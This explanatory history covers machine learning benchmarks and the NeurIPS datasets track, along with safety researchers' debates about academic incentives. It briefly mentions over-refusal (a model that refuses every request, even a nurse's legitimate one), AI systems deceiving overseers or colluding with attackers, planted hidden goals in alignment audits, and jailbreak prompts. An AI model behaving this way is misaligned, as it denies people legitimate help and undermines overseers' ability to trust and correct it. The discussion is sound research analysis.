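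Their argument shows that a high GLUE score is poor evidence of understanding, but not that GLUE ranked the wrong models highest. They acknowledge that researchers first demonstrated the success of BERT, a breakthrough in language modelling, on GLUE.

### The benchmark lottery

If the choice of tasks is arbitrary, a different choice might produce a different winner. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, measured how often this happens. An invented example with three methods and four tasks shows how it works:

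| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 70 | 72 | 73 |
| B | 70 | 85 | 65 | 68 | 72 |
| C | 76 | 70 | 82 | 56 | 71 |

Method A has the best average across all four tasks. If only task 1 is left out, B wins with 72.7, ahead of C with 69.3 and A with 67.3. If only task 4 is left out, C wins with 76.0, and A and B tie at 73.3. Using one or more of the four tasks gives 15 possible benchmarks, of which A wins seven, B five and C three. The inventor of C could test on just the first three tasks and truthfully report a gain of 2.7 points over the best rival.

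Dehghani's team did the same with real scores from more than 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE. There are 70 ways to choose four of those tasks. Six models came first in at least one selection, and the order of the top three differed among almost 60 of the 70 selections. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs, the overall winner did not come first on any of five individual tasks.

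The result is a little less dramatic than it sounds, because many of the 55 models were variants of the same design and small differences could decide which ranked first. About 50 of the models never ranked first. A careful reader could therefore have ruled out most of them, but would have had little reason to prefer the published winner to the runner-up.

Reviewers limit authors' choice of tasks by asking why a method was missing from one benchmark or failed to lead on another. Dehghani and colleagues think this makes matters worse by pushing authors towards the same safe benchmarks. They checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and every one used GLUE. Seven of GLUE's eight tasks involve comparing two or more pieces of text, which suits the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Researchers who invent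 a very different design have to compete on those tasks against models that others have spent years tuning.

### Why the rankings held

The invented example works only if different methods are good at different tasks. If A were best at every task, it would win all 15 benchmarks, even if they were badly chosen. Image classifiers have turned out to be much closer to this second case.

Statisticians also had reason to expect inflated scores. A test set should stay secret, but thousands of researchers had tuned their models against the same public images. Dehghani's team explain that, in theory, someone who has seen the scores of i earlier models on N test images can inflate the next score by an amount on the order of √(i/N). With 100 earlier scores and 10,000 images, that is roughly ten percentage points.

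Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for this inflation by building a new test set. They collected photographs from the same website and period as the original ones, hired workers on the same platform to check the labels, and selected 10,000 images. They then ran a decade's worth of models on both sets, including these:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
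|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and the best model's loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. The order barely changed. A straight line predicts the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

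A model that scored ten points higher than another on the old images scored about eleven points higher on the new ones. The latest models also lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than earlier models did. If researchers had merely fitted their models to the old test, the latest models should have lost the most, since their designers had seen the most earlier scores. Recht's team concluded that the new images were a little harder, and the team could recover almost the original scores by using only the easiest candidate images.

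*ImageNot* (2024) was a tougher check because it used a dataset of noisy web images that differ from ImageNet's as much as possible. It reports that the main model designs of the ImageNet years, retrained from scratch on this dataset, ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet and improved on one another by about the same amount.

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, built a general account of benchmarks around findings like these. In an essay about the book for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts nearly all of the critics' objections, including that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming, carry social biases and rely on badly paid labour. He still thinks benchmarks have produced knowledge, because they establish which models are better, and those rankings carry over to other data even when the scores do not. A flaw that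 lowers every model's score by about the same amount does not change the ranking. Even wrong labels do limited damage. According to the institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, when annotators are unreliable, collecting just one label per item is best for benchmarking.

Competition on a shared test also lets strangers compare their work without first agreeing on a theory. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that benchmark-driven research earned its first Nobel Prize in 2024. The prize recognised work on predicting protein structures, where a better score has an obvious use.

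Hardt does not extend this defence to current language models. These models train on much of the internet, so one may have trained on more material resembling the test than another. Their benchmarks also combine many tasks, and adding a weak model can change the order of the strongest ones. His position is therefore compatible with the benchmark lottery. Rankings have been stable for models that trained on the same data and did one task, but much less stable when scores are averaged over many tasks. Neither kind of ranking establishes what a score means, which was Raji's question, and *ImageNot* explicitly warns against treating its result as evidence that benchmarks measure a model's abilities correctly.

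### Ideas before scores

The complaints of 2018 were still current in May 2026, when Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argued in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* that reviewers apply a "complexity premium", taking large models and elaborate theory as signs of depth and undervaluing small experiments that isolate a cause. Diaz-Rodriguez wants a paper to start from a claim about how models work, state what pattern the claim predicts in a real model, and test for that pattern. The position paper also argues that reviewers should not reject such work mainly because it lacks a record score, or ask for larger models when the claim is not about size.

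An invented study illustrates the proposal. It tests the claim that language models stick more closely to a topic as the prompt gets longer. If the claim is true, the similarity between prompt and answer should rise with prompt length, and a flat or falling trend would refute it. The test needs only 200 private documents, prompts of 10 to 200 tokens (words or parts of words) and a few freely available models. It also includes an older kind of network that lacks the mechanism thought to cause the effect, and so should not show the effect.

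This would suit academics with little computing power. But Diaz-Rodriguez offers no data on how often reviewers reject such work, and one of the paper's own examples of good practice, an analysis of extremely wide neural networks, appeared at NeurIPS in 2018. Researchers might also design tests to confirm what they already believe. Diaz-Rodriguez considers this objection and relies on control experiments to address it. The record of image defences, whose developers also designed their own tests, suggests that controls may not be enough.

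### Where safety differs

Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint that papers fail to identify the source of their gains applies to the image defences in which a new component weakened adversarial training. An ablation might not have caught this, because the component did seem to help when the defence was tested against a weak attack.

The same cases show a gap in the defence of benchmarks, because rankings are much less trustworthy when an opponent can adapt. Adversarial training with coarse coding ranked above adversarial training alone in the original tests, but below it under a stronger attack. Recht's new photographs were harder for every model by a similar amount, whereas a weak attack favours whichever defence happens to block it.

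Averages are also less informative when an attacker can choose the task. In the invented example, the attacker will pick whichever of the four tasks a method does worst on, so only the method's lowest score matters. The lowest scores are 60 for A, 65 for B and 56 for C, so B is the safest choice even though A has the best average.

Birhane's finding that machine learning papers rarely mention potential harms probably does not apply to safety papers, which almost always name a danger in their introductions. But the method may not address that danger, as Gilmer's team found with defences for image classifiers.

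Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, argue that safety differs in kind from the problems on which benchmarks succeeded. Whether a photograph shows a bird does not depend on who is asking, but people dispute the standards for judging whether a system is aligned with human values, and researchers have proposed several conflicting definitions. After decades of use, people are confident that better scores on ordinary tasks accompany real progress, but nobody has established this for alignment. Lotfi's team fear that the field will settle on whatever it can already score. They quote Benjamin Recht, a co-author of the ImageNet replication, who wrote in 2024 that machine learning "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible and ignores those where it isn't".

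They concede that nobody can observe the ideas lost in this way. One of their historical examples also weakens their argument. The 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks made no claim to beat existing methods, and a NeurIPS reviewer doubted whether it was strong enough. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in the field.

Their distinction also fits some parts of safety better than others. Checking whether an altered image fooled a classifier, or whether a model gave someone working instructions for a weapon, is about as easy as checking whether a photograph shows a bird. But even these tests can reward the wrong behavior. If a test counts only refusals of dangerous requests, a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score, even though it will also refuse a nurse who asks which drugs are unsafe to combine.

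## 2021–2026: A conference track for datasets, benchmarks and evaluations

Until 2021, NeurIPS gave researchers little credit for building benchmarks. In a typical year it accepted fewer than five papers that focused on proposing a new dataset, and about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. Vanschoren and Yeung (2021) cited these counts in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* as evidence that the conference needed a separate track. The new track mattered to safety researchers because much of their work is measurement, such as testing how often a model helps with a dangerous request.

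Vanschoren and Yeung thought the incentives were partly to blame. A record score on one of a few famous datasets helped get a paper accepted, while tests on less familiar data from real applications were harder to publish. NeurIPS had also designed its review guidelines for papers about algorithms. Main-track submissions are anonymous, but a dataset is often hosted on a website that identifies its creators. Reviewers also need to check how the creators collected the dataset, whether it is biased and whether it will stay available.

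The low counts don't show how often reviewers rejected such papers, because Vanschoren and Yeung gave no figures for rejections. Authors who expected a rejection may have submitted elsewhere. Many authors were interested in the new track, which received 484 submissions in its first year.

### From separate rules to shared ones

In 2021 the track used single-blind review, in which reviewers know the authors' names but authors don't know the reviewers'. It had two deadlines, 4 June and 23 August, because Vanschoren and Yeung wanted to let authors submit almost continuously. Its papers appeared in separate proceedings. The track invited new datasets and benchmarks, audits of existing datasets, and studies of existing systems on new data.

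In 2022, after one year with two deadlines, the track moved to a single round of review, though with a longer rebuttal period than the main track, and its papers joined the main proceedings and poster sessions, as NeurIPS (2022) announced. From 2023 authors could choose to hide their names. The 2024 call for papers still set separate criteria and a separate deadline of 5 June. NeurIPS (2024) told reviewers in that call to consider "impact, originality, novelty, relevance", so novelty remained part of the assessment even though the track's papers rarely contain a new method.

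In 2025 the track adopted the main track's call for papers, 15 May deadline, scoring system and most of its procedures. The chairs wrote in *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) that they wanted equally rigorous standards in both tracks, partly because many papers on benchmarks and evaluations could fit either. By then the attempt to loosen the conference cycle had ended, and benchmark papers were due once a year, like papers on new algorithms.

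Acceptance became harder over the same period:

| Year | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 174 | 36.0% |
| 2022 | 447 | 163 | 36.5% |
| 2023 | 987 | 322 | 32.6% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 460 | 25.3% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | no figure from the chairs | no figure from the chairs |

The 2021 figures come from Vanschoren and Yeung's follow-up post, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (2021), and the count of 460 comes from the official list of papers on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets. NeurIPS (2023) gives 487 submissions for 2022 in its fact sheet for the 2023 conference, but it announced 447 at the time. On either figure, submissions were roughly flat in 2022, more than doubled in 2023 and nearly doubled again in 2024, so the organisers' later statement that they doubled every year up to 2024 is incorrect.

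For its first few years, the track may have been an easier way into NeurIPS. In 2023 it accepted 32.6% of submissions, compared with 26.1% in the main track. The rates were nearly equal in 2024, at 25.3% and 25.8%, and submissions to the track grew by only 10% the next year. Authors may have noticed that the advantage had gone, but the 2025 deadline was also three weeks earlier and the rules on data were stricter, either of which could have deterred them.

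### Checking the data

Many of the new rules governed access to data. In 2024 authors could, with a good reason, delay releasing a dataset for up to a year after the submission deadline. In 2025 they had to let reviewers reach the data and any code without asking the authors, or risk desk rejection. They also had to supply a file in Croissant, a standard format that lets software read a dataset's description and load its contents. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks*, explained that reviewers had lacked a reliable, standard way to assess datasets, and that the main hosting sites could now generate these files automatically.

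These rules should prevent some common failures, such as a dataset disappearing when a student leaves the university. Software can check that a link works and that the authors have named a licence, but not construct validity, for example whether a set of questions about lying measures a model's tendency to lie.

Reviewers also had trouble distinguishing stronger papers from weaker ones. The 2025 chairs noted that a dataset is less often "technically incorrect" than a method, so scores were high and bunched together, with an average of 4.25 out of 6. They asked senior area chairs to rank the papers in their batch and to write a detailed case for any paper below that average. Decisions therefore depended heavily on personal judgement about importance. The chairs accepted that a dataset for a small, neglected field might be as valuable as one for a popular problem, but they thought reviewers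 needed clearer definitions of impact and scientific relevance.

### What authors and reviewers thought of it

After the 2025 decisions, 851 authors and 155 reviewers answered an anonymous NeurIPS survey. Of the authors, 58% agreed that the new requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough, 15% saw little effect and 25% said the quality of reviews needed to improve. Complaints from this last group included reviewers who hardly engaged with rebuttals, reviewers who relied on AI-generated feedback, and an emphasis on methodological novelty over real-world impact.

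The complaint about novelty is awkward for the track, which NeurIPS had opened partly because standards meant for new algorithms did not suit this work. It is unclear how common the complaint was, because NeurIPS did not report how many of the roughly 213 people who made up that quarter of the authors mentioned novelty. It also did not separate authors whose papers were accepted from those whose papers were rejected, who had more reason to find fault with the reviewers.

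Eleven percent of the reviewers who responded said they had judged submissions from the papers alone, without directly inspecting the datasets. If each paper has three reviewers, and each independently has an 11% chance of skipping the data, the chance that at least one skips it is 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%. The true share of reviewers who skip the data could be higher than 11%, since only about 6% of the track's 2,680 reviewers responded and the conscientious ones were probably more likely to do so. Still, 77% said the data were easy to access, and 69% found the new automated reports on each dataset useful.

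### Evaluation as a subject of research

In 2026 NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets. In its announcement, NeurIPS (2026) defined evaluation to include benchmarks, user studies, audits, simulators and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). A paper did not need to introduce a model or beat a baseline (an existing method used for comparison). The track invited negative results, reproductions of earlier evaluations, and studies of how benchmarks fail.

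Under the reviewing guidelines from NeurIPS (2026), a paper counts as original if it shows that different assumptions in an evaluation lead to different scientific conclusions. For example, a researcher might reword the questions in a popular honesty test and find that a different model scores highest. The study would contain no new method and perhaps no new dataset, but it could change how people interpret every earlier result on the test.

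Authors still have to choose the right track before submitting, because NeurIPS does not move papers between tracks. In its FAQ, NeurIPS (2026) gives the example of a study that tests language models on legal work. The study belongs in Evaluations and Datasets if its main contribution is the testing and what it reveals about reliability, but in the main track if the tests support a new way of adapting a model to law. A negative result from experiments on an evaluation fits Evaluations and Datasets, while a mathematical proof that something is impossible may fit the main track's category for negative results.

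The scope changed less than the new name implies, since audits had been welcome from the start. In 2024, for example, the track published a critique that accused AI developers and researchers of safetywashing, which means presenting an improvement in general capabilities as an improvement in safety. The instructions on originality changed more, but for dataset audits the guidelines still define originality as novel documentation standards, auditing protocols or frameworks for responsible data. An audit that uses a well-known procedure to find serious errors in a widely used dataset could therefore earn a high grade for significance and a low one for originality.

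The guidelines also require dataset creators to state which claims their data can support, under what assumptions and with what limits. A dataset offered as an end in itself does not meet the standard. This comes close to what Raji and her colleagues had asked for in 2021. A dataset for training models must also be shown to improve results on some later evaluation, and NeurIPS rules out datasets with only the "potential" to help, so this part of the track still depends on better scores.

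Double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names, became the default. NeurIPS (2026) attributed the change to the track's broader scope in its call for papers, and kept single-blind review for datasets that authors cannot make anonymous. It also required code when a paper's main contribution is software that others can run, such as a benchmark suite, but not when a paper only analyses or criticises. A small team could therefore publish a critique without preparing a software package.

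NeurIPS lets authors keep some benchmark questions secret so that developers cannot train models on them, but it requires the public part to be the main contribution. Some safety data should not be public at all. NeurIPS permits restricted access where it serves the public good, provided that many people can apply, they get an answer quickly, and the arrangement will last for years. A university group with a collection of dangerous requests might struggle to run such a system.

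Papers chosen under these rules first appear at the conference that opens on 6 December 2026. In its October newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) mentioned the track but gave no submission or acceptance figures for it. Despite the new rules, reviewers may still favour a new benchmark over a critique of an old one.

### Did the track multiply benchmark papers?

The track gave more credit to datasets and benchmarks. Before it began, NeurIPS accepted about 15 papers a year on new datasets and systematic comparisons. The track accepted 174 papers in its first year and 460 in its fourth. One of the conference's four best papers of 2025, a study of how similar different language models' open-ended answers are, also came from the track, according to that year's fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025).

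Most of this credit went to new datasets. In 2021, 55% of accepted papers introduced a dataset and another 25% introduced both a dataset and a benchmark, for a total of 80%. In 2025, 84% introduced a new dataset as part of a benchmark or evaluation. If the track accepted about a quarter of its submissions that year, as it had in 2024, it accepted roughly 500 papers, of which about 420 introduced a new dataset. At most 16% did something else, such as auditing old data, building tools or running new comparisons on existing benchmarks. These figures do not measure criticism directly, because a paper with a new dataset can also criticise an old one, but they suggest that papers still usually needed a new dataset to be accepted.

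It is less clear how many of these papers exist because of the track. Some would otherwise have appeared in the main track, at another conference or in a journal. Submissions to the main track also grew between 2023 and 2025, from 12,343 to 21,575. That is a 75% increase, compared with 102% for this track. If this track had grown at the same rate as the main one, it would have received about 1,725 submissions in 2025, about 270 fewer than the 1,995 it did receive. The track probably had its largest effect at the start, when it gave an existing kind of work a place to go. General growth can account for most of the later increase, and researchers also had many new abilities and dangers to test in language models.

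The track could have given researchers a new kind of paper to produce quickly only if benchmark papers were also quick to make. One sign that they became quicker is the use of AI models to write the data. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) examined dataset papers at several conferences from 2022 to 2024 and found that the share offering new model-generated data rose steadily at all of them. A researcher can generate thousands of test questions this way in far less time than it takes to recruit experts to write them. Researchers could spend the time saved on more careful checking or on another paper before the next deadline.

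*Datasheets Aren't Enough* also reports improvements at several conferences, where more papers came to include instructions for the people labelling the data and steps to check quality. Accepted and rejected NeurIPS papers looked similar on the quality measures, which the paper attributes to the track's rules, since even the rejected papers met them. Another possible explanation is that reviewers chose papers on other grounds, such as topic or apparent novelty.

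The track could reward large projects as well as small, quick ones, though prizewinners are not typical papers. Its two award winners in 2023 were ClimSim, a collection of 5.7 billion pairs of inputs and outputs for climate simulation, and DecodingTrust, a set of safety-related tests for GPT models. A consortium of climate scientists and machine learning researchers built ClimSim. DecodingTrust had 19 authors and covered eight subjects, including privacy, toxic language, fairness and resistance to attack. It also found a difference that a single score would have hidden. GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard tests, but more vulnerable to prompts designed to get round its safeguards, possibly because it followed misleading instructions more precisely.

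It is hard to say whether safety researchers benefited more than others. NeurIPS published topic breakdowns for 2021 and 2022 with categories for computer vision, language, reinforcement learning and multimodal data, but none for safety. DecodingTrust and the safetywashing critique are individual cases, so they do not show how much of the track's growth came from safety research.

### After publication

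A benchmark is useful only if people other than its creators run it, and reviewers have to decide whether to accept it before they can see whether that happens. Holmstrom and Milgrom described a similar problem, in which an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. Authors get a publication when they release a dataset and are expected to maintain it afterwards, but they don't get a second publication for correcting the answers in the third year. The stricter hosting rules keep the files available but don't give anyone a reason to use them.

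*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that research activity was concentrated on a fairly small number of benchmarks and that many others failed to catch on. To see what set the popular ones apart, the paper compared the 20 most used and 20 least used datasets for language and vision whose first results dated from 2018. The popular datasets typically combined two smaller benchmarks, and some combined as many as eight, while the unpopular ones had only one. The difference is unlikely to be pure chance (p = 0.015), but the comparison was exploratory and tested several possible explanations, which makes a chance finding more likely. The datasets also predate the conference track.

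In language-model safety, *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) compared papers that introduced safety benchmarks with papers that did not. The benchmark papers tended to have more stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects to bookmark them or show approval. Yet the other papers usually had higher averages on measures of adoption. Both results can hold if a few of the other papers were extremely popular. For example, if five benchmark papers have 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30 stars and five other papers have 2, 3, 4, 5 and 500, the benchmark papers average 17 stars and the others 103. But if each benchmark paper is paired with each of the others, the benchmark paper has more stars in 20 of the 25 pairs.

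The lead in stars was modest and may not extend to academic use. Among the benchmark papers, the correlation between the rates of stars and citations was only 0.47, where 1 would mean that both ranked the papers identically. A star takes one click and does not mean that anyone ran the test. Neither study followed the track's own papers from year to year, so neither shows how many of the 1,119 papers it accepted between 2021 and 2024 introduced a benchmark that people still use.

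## 2020–2026: Safety researchers disagree about academic incentives

Research on losing control of very capable AI began largely outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, around 2000, and a community of researchers grew up around it and two web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Much of their money comes from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to give money where it does the most good. Members of this community have long argued, mostly in posts and comments, over whether academic incentives suit safety research. These sources show the members' opinions but are poor evidence of what universities do.

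### The argument that academic work is tractable but marginal

The 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post *The role of academia in AI Safety* called for more peer-reviewed papers and less reliance on independent researchers, arguing that publishing forces people to solve concrete problems. In a comment, Simon Skade objected that academics have to publish, so they work on what current systems allow and on "subproblems that don't take that long to solve". Skade expected advanced AI to differ greatly from current systems, and thought safety needed a few breakthroughs more than many small advances. Skade wrote that academia might solve the problem in 100 years, but that people needed a solution in ten.

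Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Academics need accepted papers to get degrees, jobs and grants.
2. Reviewers most readily accept finished, checkable results about systems that already exist.
3. Academics therefore choose safety problems that they can solve in a few months on current models.
4. Solving those problems does little to prevent the worst outcomes, which depend on harder problems that nobody knows how to divide into papers.
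5. The same people and money would achieve more under other incentives.

The conclusion is that most academic safety research is tractable but marginal, and that expanding it would reduce the main danger less than spending the same money elsewhere.

The claims about what academics need, what reviewers accept and which problems academics choose are empirical, and counts of published papers can test the last of them. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, who was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley, and Thomas Woodside estimated that the median doctoral student at a top university published two lead-author papers at top conferences in five or six years, or about one every three years. These students may still have started many short projects and failed to publish most of them, but they were not finishing a successful one every four months.

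Whether the solved problems matter depends on which risk someone considers greatest. Making current models refuse harmful requests is close to the central problem for a person who mostly fears that criminals will use a chatbot to plan an attack. Someone more worried about a future system that deceives its overseers will want to know whether today's methods would still work on it, which nobody can test until such a system exists. The claim about other incentives could in principle be tested, but that would require knowing what the same researchers would have done outside a university.

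### The streetlight effect outside universities

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth accused most of his own field of the streetlight effect, in which researchers work where progress is easy to see instead of where the important problem lies. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

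Wentworth's main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two imagined newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on getting a model to reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check its answer. After a few months she understands why this is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He produces some small results, feels encouraged and gets more funding.

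An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between an easy problem and a hard one, and every six months 90% of those on the easy problem continue, compared with 50% of those on the hard one. After two years, 33 people remain on the easy problem and 3 on the hard one. This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest and, as Wentworth acknowledges, it would also happen if the easy problem were the right one to work on.

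Wentworth adds a psychological explanation, which he calls flinching away. A newcomer glimpses the core difficulty, sees nowhere to start, turns back to something easier within seconds and finds a justification later. This part of his argument is much weaker, because he gives no way to distinguish a researcher who flinched from one who considered the hard problem and judged that nobody could solve it yet. He also assumes that most alignment work is streetlighting, and refers readers who disagree to earlier posts.

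Universities play almost no part in this story. Alice and Bob have just finished computer science degrees and rely on short grants or training programmes. Wentworth blames effective altruist student clubs for recruiting people without enough technical skill. He wants people at roughly the level of a postdoctoral physicist, which he thinks takes years of study to reach. If he is right, leaving the conference cycle would not end the streetlight effect, because funders who can see output but not importance would recreate it, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict.

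Reviewers on LessWrong later disagreed about the post. One praised the account of streetlighting but doubted that good researchers must aim directly at "the problem", since curiosity and good taste can also lead to valuable work. Another argued that much of what Wentworth criticised was a correct preference for tractable problems, and cited a comment by the researcher Leo Gao that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. On that view, the quality of the average safety paper matters less than whether academic incentives drive away the few people who could solve the hard problems.

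### Benchmarks as a way to build a field

In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside drew nearly the opposite lesson from academic machine learning. They called its conferences and citation counts "broken", and shared the complaint that reviewers prefer complicated methods. Yet researchers working under this system had built programs that could colour old photographs, beat professional poker players and predict how proteins fold. Hendrycks and Woodside argued that the field usually advanced once it had a defined goal, a way to measure progress and a reason for people to pursue it. They wanted to turn parts of safety, such as making models honest or detecting unusual inputs, into problems of this kind, alongside existing approaches.

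They argued that a shared measure lets researchers notice small gains that add up. It can also, they said, make a hard problem manageable, as when a bicycle designer tests in a wind tunnel before going on the road. They cited computer vision in the 1980s as a warning, because very able people treated it as applied mathematics for years without solving it.

They also argued that people and datasets outlast methods. In machine learning, new techniques regularly make old ones useless, so hardly anyone who worried about safety in the late 2000s could have invented a method that still worked in 2022. But if more people had taken up the subject in 2009, there would have been more professors to train students by 2022. So a marginal paper might be worth writing because it helps train a researcher.

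Hendrycks and Woodside also defend small improvements. Raising a system's reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% cuts failures from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Critics reply that a powerful AI system would seek out whatever weakness remained. Hendrycks and Woodside answer that defences can also include AI systems, so the outcome depends on the gap between attack and defence, and a modest gain in defence can matter. They concede that the defending systems might collude with the attacker, and that defence would probably fail against a single system far more intelligent than all the others.

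A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* suggested that the safety community should create the "ImageNet Challenge" of alignment for academics to win. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, doubted that academics were especially good at solving well-defined problems. He thought, for example, that companies had made most of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations happen inside a neural network. The post's author answered that academics had produced SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's outputs. Lukas Gloor objected that anyone who can simplify alignment without losing the important part may already have solved the hardest part.

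Some researchers at companies also want measurable goals. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Sam Marks of Anthropic complained that alignment researchers struggle to explain what they are trying to do or whether it is working. Without an agreed measure, Marks argued, they can't tell which lines of research deserve more effort, and they defer to a few prominent people who disagree with one another. Marks proposed a measure for alignment auditing, the investigation of models for hidden goals or bad behaviour. Researchers plant a flaw in a model, give an automated investigator various tools and count how often it finds the flaw. A new tool counts as progress if it raises the success rate.

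Marks acknowledged that his team had only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits and had used it both to develop and to evaluate the investigator. Tools that find planted flaws may miss natural ones.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, called "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron, arguing that great advances bring new concepts that can't be measured on the old scale. Marks replied that a real insight should let the people who have it do something others can't. For example, physicists in 1945 showed they understood the atom by getting a far bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. Ngo agreed that researchers should keep track of unsolved problems, but said that predicting which ones a theory like Darwin's would solve is about as hard as inventing the theory.

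The history of image defences supports the claim that benchmarks attract researchers more than the claim that they lead to progress. A benchmark can bring people into a field before anyone knows whether it measures the right thing. The easy score for image defences drew dozens of papers, but most of the defences failed.

### What peer review might add

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal and previously at Cambridge, thinks safety researchers outside academia lose a lot by not publishing there. In *Publish or perish* (2023), he recounts telling some of them to send their work to machine learning venues. They answered that they already talked to everyone they wanted to reach, did not know how to write such papers and had no time to learn. Krueger thought they were cutting themselves off from strangers with useful expertise. He added, in what he called a cynical view,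 that unpublished research has a "moat" around it, because newcomers must approach the people who did it and more skilled rivals are less likely to show that it is wrong. He said he was not accusing anyone of bad motives.

In the discussion under Krueger's post, Byrnes objected that researchers already put too much effort into "legible signs of progress" and too little into actual progress, because the signs win them grants, jobs and status. He estimated that for some projects, getting the results into a machine learning conference would at least halve the time left for working things out and discussing them with other safety researchers. The loss would be greater if the prospect of review changed which problem people chose. He thought a blog post in plain language could reach as many machine learning researchers and take far less time.

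David Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, replied that people easily mistake their work for progress when it duplicates earlier research or has obvious gaps, which reviewers would quickly point out. He also pointed out that most of the benefit of publishing goes to others. For example, a paper might take its author 100 extra hours but later save the author 40 hours and other researchers 200. An author who considers only their own time won't write it, although it would save the field 140 hours overall.

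Reviewers' contribution to rigour is less certain. They accepted Sabre and many other image defences that later failed. Outsiders could find the faults because the papers contained precise claims and usually came with code. This supports Krueger's point about exposure to rivals more than it justifies trust in three reviewers. Researchers can also get some of this exposure by posting a paper online without review, which Byrnes and Manheim both thought was often worthwhile.

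Krueger chose a university over a company partly because he thought he could train more new researchers there. He estimated that a professor could train about ten in five years, compared with about three for someone in industry. Rohin Shah, who edited an alignment newsletter, disagreed. He expected good research to bring in more people than direct mentoring would. Krueger's figures are guesses, and the advantage takes years to appear, so it matters less to anyone who expects dangerous systems soon.

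In the interview *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination* (2023), Krueger said he did not think alignment could be solved to the standard that existential safety requires. People would therefore have to agree not to develop or deploy some systems, which would need wide support among academics and the public. On this view, a safety paper that solves no fundamental problem may still matter if it persuades other computer scientists to take the danger seriously.

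### How much academic work should count

Supporters of the "marginal" argument may also overlook useful academic work because the researchers doing it do not call it safety research. In 2020, Gavin Leech argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that academia's contribution was large. The community devoted to AI safety was tiny compared with even a single academic subfield. Some ordinary AI research also helps with short-term safety, and some short-term safety research helps with long-term risks. A house-cleaning robot, for example, must learn not to throw away valuables just because they are dusty, and teaching it this is a small alignment problem. Leech estimated academia's contribution by counting researchers, then discounted the work of those outside the safety community by 80%.

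Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, thought there was about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions, but guessed that effective altruists had done about 70% of the work by value. He thought the core problems needed people who were deliberately trying to solve them. He added that many doctoral students in safety had advisers without much insight into long-term alignment.

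An invented example shows how much depends on the discount. Suppose there are 100 dedicated safety researchers and 1,000 academics doing related work:

| Discount on each academic's work | Academics' work, in dedicated researchers | Academia's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 90% |
| 80% | 200 | 67% |
| 96% | 40 | 29% |
| 98% | 20 | 17% |

Shlegeris's guess corresponds to a discount of about 96%. Another commenter thought a related penalty, for working on a relevant topic without knowing about the danger, might be 10% or as much as 98%. Nobody in the discussion had data to narrow that range. Leech said he had counted people because it was easy, and asked for a better measure of useful output.

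Academic research could also contribute a lot to AI safety overall and still leave a necessary part undone. If safe AI requires both robustness against unusual inputs and a way to give systems the right goals, more work on robustness can't make up for neglect of goals. Skade and Wentworth fear something close to this.

### Fashion, fame and funders

Researchers outside academia also have incentives. Krueger compared LessWrong and the Alignment Forum to a badly functioning social science, in which trends, personality and celebrity influence what people value. One reader agreed and predicted that, without rigour or measurement, researchers would gain status by naming new research directions, inventing terms, using impressive mathematics and pleasing insiders. The reader noted that these habits closely resembled the faults Lipton and Steinhardt had found in machine learning papers, but thought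 a sincere belief in the importance of the work might restrain people.

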